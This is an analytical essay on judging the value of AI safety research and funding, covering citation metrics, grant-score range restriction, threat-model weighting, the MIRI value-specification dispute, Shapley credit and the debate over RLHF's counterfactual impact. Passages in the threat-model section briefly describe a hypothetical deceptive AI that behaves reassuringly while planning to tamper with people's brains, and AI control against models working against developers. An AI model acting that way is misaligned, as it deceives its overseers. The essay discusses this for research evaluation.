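Some research takes even longer to find its use than TRACES would suggest. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored more than 22 million papers for late recognition. For each paper, they drew a straight line on a graph from its citations in the year it came out to its citations in its best year. They then added up how far the paper fell below that line in each year:

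*B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)*

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t* and *ℓₜ* is the height of the line. Dividing by *cₜ* gives more weight to years with few citations. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. If nobody cites a paper for ten years and then 50 people do, it scores 225.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between ordinary papers and neglected ones. Most papers had low scores for delayed recognition, but many became highly influential more than 50 years after publication. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on statistics received little attention for over a century. The most extreme cases often became important outside the discipline they were published in, where an evaluator might not think to look.

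Long neglect is still evidence that a paper won't matter. In an earlier study summarised in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan found that a deeply neglected paper's chance of being discovered falls rapidly as the neglect continues. Anyone who defends an unsuccessful research direction by pointing to Pearson is choosing an example from the papers that people eventually noticed.

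AI safety research that people rediscover after 50 years may be a scientific success, but it can't prevent a catastrophe that happens after 20. An evaluator in 2026 might reasonably call a theory of agency from 2016 unfinished, and by 2066 the theory could be famous but still have come too late. How long to wait before judging a safety priority therefore also depends on when one expects the danger, which is disputed.

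### What funded projects reveal about a funder's judgment

A complete record of funded projects would still leave out the rejected applications, which makes it hard to tell whether the funder chooses well. This problem is called range restriction. A score that separates good applications from bad ones can seem almost useless when an evaluator looks only at the applications that scored highest.

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, for example, panels of scientists score grant applications. The NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and funds applications more or less in that order until the money runs out. In 2015 two economists compared the percentiles of 137,215 funded grants with the grants' later results. A percentile about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications,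 even after they allowed for the field, the year and the applicant's earlier work. They concluded that the panels could recognise promising science.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because by then the NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, the percentile accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant with more citations than the median and one with fewer, choosing the grant with the better percentile would identify the more cited one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

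Range restriction can produce such a result even if the panels are good at their job. Let ρ be the correlation between score and result among all applicants, and let *u* be the spread of scores in the selected group divided by the spread among all applicants. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation *r* in the selected group is

*r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)*

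Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, so scores account for 25% of the variation among all applicants. The best fifth of the percentiles covers a fifth of the range, which makes *u* equal to 0.2. The correlation in the selected group is then about 0.11, and scores account for only 1.3% of the variation, close to what Fang and colleagues found.

This doesn't prove that the panels are good, because the NIH didn't fund most of the lowest-ranked applications and nobody knows how they would have turned out. The 2015 analysis also found that the relationship was steepest among the very best scores, and Fang and colleagues found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. Extrapolating from that steep part to all applicants would probably make the panels look better than they are.

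The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point was associated with a difference of about 9.6 citations, so ten points were associated with about 96. That is a substantial gap, given that the average grant in the full data set received 291 citations, though they point out that changes in citation habits over the years may explain part of it. Because individual grants vary so much, a difference of this kind can be valuable to a funder with thousands of grants but invisible to someone judging ten. The same arithmetic applies to other measures of success.

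If an evaluator of AI safety funding finds that a funder's favourite grants did no better than its marginal ones, the funder may have ranked the applications badly, or it may have ranked them well and funded only the top of the list. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know what became of some rejected applications.

In 2019, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended grants of $20,000 and $28,000 for two projects that private donors ended up funding instead. The charity overseeing the fund had turned down one grant, on legal grounds and because it fell outside the fund's scope, and hadn't yet decided on the other. Because the managers had wanted to fund both projects, the results can't be used to judge the applicants whom the managers rejected.

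Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that the NIH then choose among these by lottery. A lottery would show what difference the money makes, because the winners and losers would be similar. To test its own ranking, a funder would also have to occasionally fund an application it would normally reject.

### The argument from a good track record

Predictions go through the same kind of selection as grants. In 2026, a former journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why he had come to trust the people who worried about AI early. In 2015 he had attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. He was alarmed that so many people there were talking about AI rather than poverty or animal welfare, and he wrote a critical article.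 He now thinks it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

His evidence includes what people he met went on to do: Chris Olah, who more or less founded mechanistic interpretability and helped found Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. He doesn't claim they were right about everything. He credits them with being open to the idea that AI could change the world quickly, and calls his increased trust in their community a blunt heuristic.

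He also writes that he doesn't remember everyone he talked to at the conference. The people he names are the ones who later became prominent, and he would be much more likely to forget someone who made the same bet and achieved nothing. A fairer sample would start from the attendance list, or from every dated prediction that a defined group made before 2016.

The three careers all depended on AI becoming important, so, like grants based on one worldview, they count for less than three separate successes. Like Critch's early forecast about deep learning, being right to take AI seriously is only weak evidence that someone can judge which research will make AI safe.

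The argument is stronger where he compares the community with other groups. He had assumed that if AI were about to transform society, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, but most weren't. A correct prediction is more impressive when well-informed institutions failed to make it.

Even so, a small group's success has to be judged against the number of small groups that were predicting something dramatic. If 20 groups each predicted a different revolution, and each independently had a 10% chance of being right, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was right. Any group that was right would look remarkably far-sighted afterwards. The former journalist recognises part of this problem and mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose similar speculation went badly.

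His best evidence is a set of forecasts about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. He found them very accurate, except that both forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. But the forecasts covered only one year and were about AI progress rather than the value of safety research.

One commenter accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress but doubted that its work had reduced the danger. He argued that companies wanted reliable products and would have studied interpretability anyway. A defender replied with a list of achievements, including government safety institutes, independent testing organisations and programmes that train researchers. Another participant pointed out that this didn't answer the objection, because the first commenter had questioned whether such things help and whether they would have happened without the community.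 The list also left out projects that came to nothing.

Such a list can also easily leave out harm. A third commenter suggested that early concern about AI safety might have made the race to build powerful systems start sooner and run faster, partly by encouraging the founding of OpenAI, though he hadn't studied the history closely enough to say whether it did. If it did, an evaluator who counted only useful and useless projects would miss the community's largest effect.

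The discussion also shows how an inaccurate forecast can be counted as a success. The sceptical commenter had once thought it ludicrous to forecast AGI by 2047. He now considers that forecast too cautious, and sees this as a further reason to believe that the community was right. The forecast did well as a claim that AI deserved attention, but its date will have been wrong by many years if AGI arrives in the 2020s. A scorer who judges forecasts that were too slow by whether the technology deserved attention should judge forecasts of other technologies that were too fast in the same way, and should choose the standard before checking the results.

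A funder's mistake about when AGI will arrive can be expensive. In 2019, someone who expected AGI in 2047 had good reason to support theoretical work that might take 20 years to become useful, while someone who expected it in 2028 would have wanted methods that engineers could apply within a few years. Both could later say they had been right about AI, but at most one would have funded the research in time.

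## How a change of threat model changes the verdict

An evaluator with a complete record of a funder's decisions still has to decide which danger the research should have reduced, because the same project can matter a great deal under one threat model and hardly at all under another. Suppose engineers build a tool that detects when an AI model is hiding its aims. The tool could be very valuable if the danger is a deceptive model, but it would do nothing to stop a terrorist from getting an obedient model to help design a virus. Removing virology from the model's training data would help more against the terrorist but very little against deception.

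The table uses invented numbers to compare two research directions. The middle columns show how many units of risk each direction removes if a given threat is the real one. The last two columns average those figures, weighted by how probable the evaluator thinks each threat is.

| Direction | If threat 1 is real | If threat 2 is real | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Average with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
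|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A leads by 6.6 to 2.6. With the weights reversed, B leads by 4.4 to 2.4. A funder who chose A can go from looking wise to looking foolish even though nobody has learned anything new about either direction. If *w* is the weight on threat 1, A leads when

8*w* + 1(1 − *w*) > 2*w* + 5(1 − *w*)

which is true whenever *w* is above 0.4.

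This calculation treats the threats as alternatives, so more weight on one means less on the other, but both threats can be real. If the evaluator raises threat 2 from 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves threat 1 at 0.8, A still scores higher, 7.2 to 5.6. The verdict can therefore depend on whether a new threat model replaced an old one or was added to it.

### How the threat models changed

In the mid-2010s, many people in AI safety feared that a system would leap to superintelligence, far beyond human abilities, and then pursue a fixed goal to the letter. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, did much to develop this view. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) collects examples. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, citing a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, includes the example of a superintelligence that steals resources and kidnaps test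 subjects in order to cure cancer. In a talk the same year, MIRI's Nate Soares used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. This threat model raised the value of research on specifying safe goals and on the theory of ideal agents, and made experiments on the weak systems of the day look less useful.

The success of deep learning changed expectations about how AGI would arrive, and DeepMind's 2022 threat model assumed that developers would build it by scaling up deep learning. If systems improve gradually, researchers can test their ideas on weaker ones first, so experiments with human feedback became more valuable and attempts to write down a goal by hand became less so. Interpretability research also became more valuable, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows.

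Because that threat model included a deceptive system, it made research on detecting deception more valuable, along with research on AI control, which tries to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developers. It made ordinary tests of behaviour less valuable. Yudkowsky had already raised the worry about deception in a 2016 talk, where he described an AI built to produce smiles that behaves reassuringly while it works out how to tamper with people's brains.

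In May 2020 Critch and Krueger published the report that led to Critch's scores. *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), explains that the report introduced prepotence, a property weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner, but enough to threaten humanity's existence. Critch's focus on interactions among many prepotent systems raised the value of research on group decisions and cooperation.

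It also counted against research on aligning one system with one person. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* explains that such research could speed up deployment and so bring on the dangers of many systems sooner. That effect would make A's entry under threat 2 in the table above negative. If the entry were −6 instead of 1, A's average with the reversed weights would fall from 2.4 to −3.2, and a funder who accepted those weights would do better to fund nothing than to fund A.

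Misuse became more prominent as models learned things that criminals could use, and by 2025 DeepMind's plans covered it alongside misalignment. This threat model raised the value of testing models for dangerous knowledge but lowered the value of making them more obedient, because an obedient model also obeys malicious users.

People have long speculated that AI could speed up its own development, and by 2024 researchers were testing how well models could do AI research. This threat model raises the value of such tests and of safety research that AI can help with, and lowers the value of projects that need decades. Automated research could also mean that people have to oversee systems smarter than themselves sooner.

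Most of these threat models added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Someone who starts to worry about misuse has no reason to think deception is less likely, so research on deception keeps its value but has more competition for funding. The main exception is the threat model of an AI with a hand-written goal, because deep learning largely replaced the kind of system that was supposed to have one.

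### A score of 2 and a rank of 11

In 2020 Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues ranked the safety of multi-agent interactions 11th among dozens of research areas. Together, these ratings might seem to show that Critch underrated a direction the field later came to value.

O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers on those areas, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The respondents chose the broad categories they knew about, then marked their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and implementing the solutions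 would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The other, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The survey's "promise score" multiplies the two averages:

*promise = average importance × average tractability*

The highest possible score is 25. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas with two or fewer ratings on either question, and ranked the other 76.

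| | Critch | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2020 | December 2024 to March 2025 |
| Area | Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions |
| Judges | One researcher | Seven respondents |
| Harm considered | Extinction or something comparably bad | More than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage |
| Question | How much would contributions help, given how people will probably use them? | How much would solutions help if people implemented them, and how far would $10 million go? |
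| Result | 2 out of 10 | 17.63 out of 25 |

The two areas overlap but differ. Critch scored a field in which researchers train several agents to interact, often just to make them better at their tasks. The survey area covers how the tendencies of individual agents combine in a group, and includes applying lessons from multi-agent reinforcement learning to systems built on language models. O'Brien and colleagues include a paper by Critch and two co-authors among their examples of work in this area.

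Critch saw the complexity of multi-agent systems as the main source of existential risk, but he gave the field a low score of 2 because he expected companies to use its results to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. He saw more potential in research on cooperation between separately trained agents, but worried that machines might learn to cooperate with one another and leave people out.

The survey's importance question excludes most of this worry because it asks respondents to assume that people implement the solutions. In the product *T × Y × U × R*, this sets *Y* and *U* to 1. Tractability restores part of *Y*, but nothing restores *U* or accounts for the harm that research might do along the way. A respondent who thought an area would make the world more dangerous could only choose "strongly disagree", just like someone who thought it useless. In a written comment, one respondent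 did worry that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, could also advance those abilities.

Critch could therefore have given the survey area a 5 for importance in 2020 without changing anything in his table. Someone would have to ask the same people the same question at both dates to find out whether opinion had changed.

The rank is also sensitive to single ratings. The seven importance ratings average 4.57 and the seven tractability ratings average 3.86. The area ranked 11th, but it would have come 16th if one person had marked tractability a point lower, and tied for 8th if that person had marked it a point higher. The small number of raters is a bigger problem than multiplying answers on a five-point scale, since renumbering the scale from 0 to 4 leaves the area in 11th place. The top-ranked area had only three ratings for importance, all of them 5s.

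Different people also rated different areas. All six areas on interactions among agents came in the top 18, and the people who rated them had chosen that category as their expertise. They may understand the danger best, or they may overrate their own field. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for overrating. If these raters were half a point too generous on both questions, the 11th-ranked area would belong in 39th place.

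O'Brien and colleagues wrote that an area needed an average of at least 4 on both questions to make their list of the 15 most promising. This area is on the list with a tractability score of 3.86, which is below their own cutoff. They advise readers to treat the results as directional and not as ground truth.

Social choice is a better example of a disagreement about threats. Critch gave it a 7 because he expected widely available, individually aligned AI to make society too complex and fast for people to govern without algorithms. The closest survey area, which combines social choice theory with the design of incentives and communication between agents, came 64th. Its five importance ratings average 2.8, which leans slightly toward disagreement. Someone who fears a virus or a cyberattack in the next few years has little reason to value research on fair group decisions, but that research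 is central under Critch's threat model. Still, Critch's score and five survey ratings are too few to show what the field believes.

An evaluator could also mistake the areas missing from the survey's ranking for low priorities, when in fact they had too few ratings to rank. Critch gave accountability an 8 and fairness a 6, but every survey area in those two categories was left out for this reason, as were tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

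### Refuted, revised or misread

People who say that an old threat model was wrong may mean that events refuted it, that its supporters revised it, or that critics had misread it. If events refuted it, research that helps only against that threat has lost its value, though funding it may have been reasonable at the time. If its supporters revised it, some of the research may still be useful. If critics misread it, there is no reason to change the score.

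Barnett's 2023 post began a dispute about which of these had happened to MIRI's threat model. He divided the problem into two parts. Developers would first need a usable way to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and would then need to get an AI to pursue the outcomes judged good. He argued that MIRI had expected both to be hard, quoting Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But OpenAI's GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers when asked whether something was good or bad, and usually did what people meant. Barnett concluded that the first part was easier than MIRI had thought and that its researchers should become somewhat more optimistic.

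Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was making it want the right things. Barnett answered that he hadn't accused MIRI of saying otherwise, and had said so repeatedly in the post. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother out of a burning building. He complained that people misrepresent the essay as a claim that AI wouldn't understand human values. He said its point was how much information it takes to describe those values.

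Critics who think GPT-4 refuted MIRI simply by understanding people have clearly misread MIRI. The 2017 agenda already stated that a system smart enough to work out its designers' goals might still not pursue them.

But MIRI's researchers also misjudged how early AI would become good with language. In a remark that Barnett quotes, MIRI's Rob Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to be this good with language before it could match people in general science, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a comment that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. His praise for a witty line is weak evidence of a considered forecast, but it fits Bensinger's admission. Barnett suspected that much of the old pessimism came from expecting language skills to arrive just before superintelligence,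 too late to help with alignment.

There is also evidence that people changed their views and forgot doing so. One reviewer of the post recalled that in 2007 the community, including the reviewer, thought it was impossible to get approximate human values into a convenient form without first building a superintelligence that would kill everyone. By 2023 they had learned that a trained language model could do it. The reviewer thought the defensive replies came from people who hadn't noticed changing their minds, and suspected themself of the same habit. The reviewer was recalling views from 16 years earlier, so this account is no more reliable than the memories on the other side.

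Both sides had the written records, which usually help with disputes like this, but they read them differently. MIRI's phrase "value specification" could mean getting human values into a form that a computer can use, or getting an AI to adopt them as its goals. GPT-4 is strong evidence about the first but much weaker evidence about the second.

The participants also disagreed about how much the first part mattered. One reply compared asking GPT-4 what is good to writing a short program that phones a random person, which solves nothing. Another commenter objected that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes it. The objection is fair, but it shows only that good judgment would be available to the system, not that the system would act on it.

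An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose AI goes well only if developers solve both parts of the problem, with independent chances of 30% for judging outcomes and 10% for getting an AI to pursue the good ones. The chance of success is then

0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

If language models raise the first chance from 30% to 90%, the overall chance of success rises from 3% to 9%. Someone on Barnett's side might emphasise that it has tripled, but a pessimist can point out that failure is still 91% likely. Research on the second part also becomes more valuable. Raising its chance of success from 10% to 20% would once have added 3 percentage points to the overall chance, and would now add 9. Progress on one part of a threat model can therefore be a reason to spend more on the other.

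One more pessimistic participant considered the rise of deep learning a huge setback for alignment, because trained networks are so opaque, and the central role of language models only a small improvement. Another participant, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether much more powerful ones would do so robustly. In one of the most useful contributions to the discussion, he said he would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models impossible to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules) without relying on separate filters.

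A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his conclusion. He now claimed, more narrowly, that around 2015 many people feared AI would follow a flawed goal with disastrous literalness, and that current language models mostly don't behave that way. Even this is hard to measure. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* that no major benchmark tests whether an AI does what its user means. Barnett relies mostly on everyday experience with models, which is good evidence about ordinary requests but weak evidence about a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

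The fairest way to judge MIRI's threat model is probably claim by claim. Critics misread what MIRI said about understanding human values. MIRI wrongly expected language ability to arrive late. Whether it will be hard to give a very powerful system the right goals is still an open question. A single mark for the whole threat model would ignore at least one of these findings.

### Choosing a yardstick

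After working out what an old threat model claimed, an evaluator still has to choose which threat model to score the research against. A funder who shared MIRI's worries might, for instance, have made a 2016 grant for a method by which AI could learn human values from examples.

The grant looks sensible when scored against the funder's original threat model. This score measures whether the funder chose research that suited the danger they had in mind. It doesn't measure whether they were worried about the right danger, so excellent research against an absurd threat would get full marks. The evaluator therefore has to judge separately how well the evidence in 2016 supported the threat model.

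Judging the research by today's threat model helps a funder decide whether to include it in next year's budget. Language models can already judge many everyday outcomes, so someone mainly worried about misuse would probably see little reason to renew the grant. But judging the 2016 decision by the same threat model blames the funder for lacking ten years of later evidence. That verdict may also change, since today's threat model could look as dated in 2036 as the enchanted broom does now.

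Weighting several threat models lets an evaluator judge whether the grant was a good bet when nobody knew which danger was real. The evaluator should score the original decision with the weights that the evidence supported in 2016, and choose the next grant with today's weights. The 2016 weights are hard to recover because hindsight bias can easily inflate the weight on whichever threat later became prominent. A small error can reverse the result. In the first table, A leads 4.15 to 3.65 when threat 1 has a weight of 0.45, but B leads 3.95 to 3.45 when that weight is 0.35.

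An evaluator who uses weights can also give credit for hedging. Suppose a funder isn't sure which pair of weights in the first table is right, and each direction's benefit is proportional to the money it gets. Putting all the money into A could produce 2 units less benefit than the best choice, and putting it all into B could produce 4 units less. Putting two-thirds into A and the rest into B produces about 1.3 units less under either pair. An evaluator who uses only one threat model will count part of that spending as a mistake, although splitting the money was a reasonable response to the uncertainty.

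If people can't agree on the weights, the evaluator can report the break-even point instead of a winner. In the first table, A was the better choice for anyone who put more than 40% of the weight on threat 1. This stays true when opinions about the threats change, and needs correcting only if someone learns more about what A or B can do.

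## Estimating what would have happened without the research

With a threat model, an evaluator can work out what kind of research would help, but not how much a particular project did help. For that, they have to estimate its counterfactual impact, which Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes as a subtraction:

*counterfactual impact of an agent = value of the world − value of the world without the agent*

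The agent can be a person, a funder or a whole field, and the answer depends on which of these the evaluator takes away.

The research's impact also depends on replaceability, meaning who else would have done the work, and when. If a second team would have published the same method eight months later, the first team made it available eight months earlier. The first team may also have changed the direction of later work. Suppose its method lets people easily adjust what a model is rewarded for, and the second team would have published a cruder version. If everyone builds on whichever version appears first, the difference can last long after the eight months are over.

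Safety research can also speed up commercial products, by a different amount. Suppose a project gives safety researchers a method *s* months early and brings products forward by *p* months. If each month is worth *b* to safety research, and each month of earlier products does harm *h*, then

*net value = b × s − h × p*

With invented values of 1 for *b*, 5 for *h* and 24 for *s*, the project is worth +14 if *p* is 2 and −6 if *p* is 6. It breaks even when *p* is 4.8 months.

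People often defend risky research by arguing that someone else would have done it anyway. If a rival was only half as far behind as the evaluator thought, *s* and *p* both halve, so the total halves but keeps its sign. The argument therefore reduces a project's estimated net effect, whether that effect is harmful or useful. It can change the estimate from harmful to useful only if *p* shrinks by more than *s* does. This can happen, for example, when safety researchers can study a method years before the underlying models are good enough to sell.

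### Credit that adds up to more than the total

Suppose two funders each give $500,000 to a project that prevents 100 deaths, and the project needed both grants to survive. If either funder had withheld its grant, all 100 people would have died. By simple subtraction, each funder can therefore claim 100 lives, and together they claim 200, although the project saved only 100. If instead each funder would have covered the other's share, taking either one away changes nothing, and neither can claim any lives.

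The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids both results. One imagines the contributors joining in every possible order, works out how much each adds on joining, and takes the average. For the first of two funders,

*Shapley value = ½ × [V(first alone) − V(nobody)] + ½ × [V(both) − V(second alone)]*

where *V* is the number of lives saved with only those funders taking part. If the project needs both grants, this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50. If either funder would have paid for everything, it is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0, which is also 50. The shares always add up to the total, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Shapley values* explains, and contributors who add the same amount get the same credit.

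The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit afterwards, but it can be a bad guide to the next grant. Suppose one project would save 60 lives and another funder is certain to pay for it, while a second project would save 20 lives and nobody else will fund it. A funder who joins the first project gets a Shapley value of 30 but saves no additional lives, whereas one who pays for the second gets 20 and saves 20 lives. To choose a grant, a funder needs the simple counterfactual, which is the difference their own funding would make, however hard that is to estimate.

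### The early work on RLHF

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) is the most detailed public argument about the counterfactual impact of a safety project. In it, Paul Christiano defends his own work on RLHF, the method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs.

Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017. The first project there used human feedback to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. He hoped to have a version for language models by the first half of 2018, but his schedule turned out to be about 2.5 times too optimistic. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished that version in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind, and left OpenAI himself at the start of 2021. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF.

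Christiano argues that researchers had to get the simple method, training AI on human judgments, working before they could make progress on harder problems, such as how to train a model on tasks whose results people can't judge. Before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive for this to be practical, so they weren't interested in how such training might fail. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other and a person decides who is right.

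He accepts that RLHF also makes AI more useful and profitable, which brings dangerous systems closer. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of three years is just over three days). He added these figures in a footnote long after he wrote the post, so they are estimates made in hindsight. He doesn't think a week's acceleration would have done major harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018.

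He also thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations, instead of RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because anyone could talk to it and because few people had noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The public would have noticed the improvement eventually, probably when GPT-4 appeared.

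Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2019, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, largely because it started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he credited most of its success to RLHF. He didn't think other companies had been about to develop the method. The only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

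Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if Christiano had warned that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano.

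Both comparisons can be right because they remove different people. If only Christiano disappears, Schulman is a good replacement. If everyone who worked on RLHF for safety reasons disappears, or everyone Christiano might have persuaded to stop, Schulman disappears too. The first comparison suits judging one researcher's career, and the second suits judging the safety community's decision to work on RLHF at all.

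### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He listed other events that had affected investment, such as the founding of OpenAI and decisions by Google's leaders, and complained that if each was as important as Habryka implied, together they would explain far more than all of the variation in investment. A commenter answered that counterfactual impacts often add up to more than the total. For example, if two people found a company and neither would have done so without the other, each person's counterfactual impact is the whole company.

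Christiano later found a flaw in his own objection. The typical sizes of independent effects don't simply add up, because it is their variances that add. If AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Much of the remaining disagreement came from their using different totals for AI investment. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200–500 billion. That made ChatGPT's share 2–5%, which Christiano said he would probably accept. Christiano then estimated that if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the extra money was aimed at AGI perhaps three to five times more directly than most AI spending, and he gave some weight to the possibility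 that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than this. When he learned that ChatGPT had grown faster than any consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

The dispute that began over $10 billion therefore narrowed to a difference of about a factor of five between the two men's estimates of the product's effect. Their disagreement about RLHF's effect narrowed less, because they still disagreed about how much of the product's success RLHF explained.

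### What the InstructGPT comparisons show

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, reopened the argument in *What just happened?* (2026). He thinks alignment researchers did a lot to advance AI capabilities in the name of safety, and RLHF is one of his main examples. He disputes Christiano's claim that supervised learning would have done nearly as well, citing tests of InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT.

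*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers made the InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly. InstructGPT therefore had both supervised training and RLHF.

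Ngo quotes OpenAI's statement that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. He mistakenly adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised training. Ouyang and colleagues used the original GPT-3, which had neither supervised training nor RLHF. The large supervised model appears in the same chart only as the baseline against which they scored every model. A preference for the small model over a supervised model of that size would be striking evidence for RLHF, but this result reflects both kinds of training together, so it can't show that supervised training alone would have fallen short.

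A more relevant result in the paper is that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the large supervised model's 73.4% of the time. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. A 73.4% preference rate is a substantial advantage, and it counts against Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well.

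The InstructGPT results don't show that ChatGPT needed RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage and another 33,000 for the rankings. Without RLHF, OpenAI could have spent the money for the rankings on more example answers, which might have closed some of the gap between the supervised and RLHF models. Only 8.4% of the prompts in the ranking data were for chat. Contractors' preferences also don't measure whether millions of people will use a product, which also depends on its price and how easy it is to use.

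Ngo also mentions an objection from the AI researcher Beth Barnes that InstructGPT may have learned to please the particular people who rated it. In a preliminary check, Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This makes it less likely that the models learned individual raters' tastes, but they could still have learned tricks that work on most raters.

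Ngo at first thought Barnes's objection made little difference to his point, but when a commenter pressed him, he accepted that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still complained that Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, had published evidence of RLHF's enormous effects and then left it out of his retrospective. This complaint is partly right despite the misreading. Christiano's post links to the paper but doesn't discuss its comparison between RLHF and supervised training, which any reader would want to know about. But in that comparison, contractors preferred RLHF by about three to one, which is much less dramatic than a hundredfold difference in size.

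The commercial products are weaker evidence than these tests. Ngo and Habryka cited Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot, as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. Habryka called it "economically unviable", but he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF didn't, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

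OpenAI also sold two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, but only text-davinci-003 had been through the full RLHF process. Christiano saw real but modest differences between them. Even this comparison is imperfect, because text-davinci-002 had been trained on the answers that human raters scored highest, which some people would already call a form of RLHF. One commenter suggested that supervised training is nearly as good at producing good answers, but that RLHF is better at preventing terrible ones. If so, RLHF could matter a lot to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, even if it made little difference to the average conversation.

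### The argument over what to compare with

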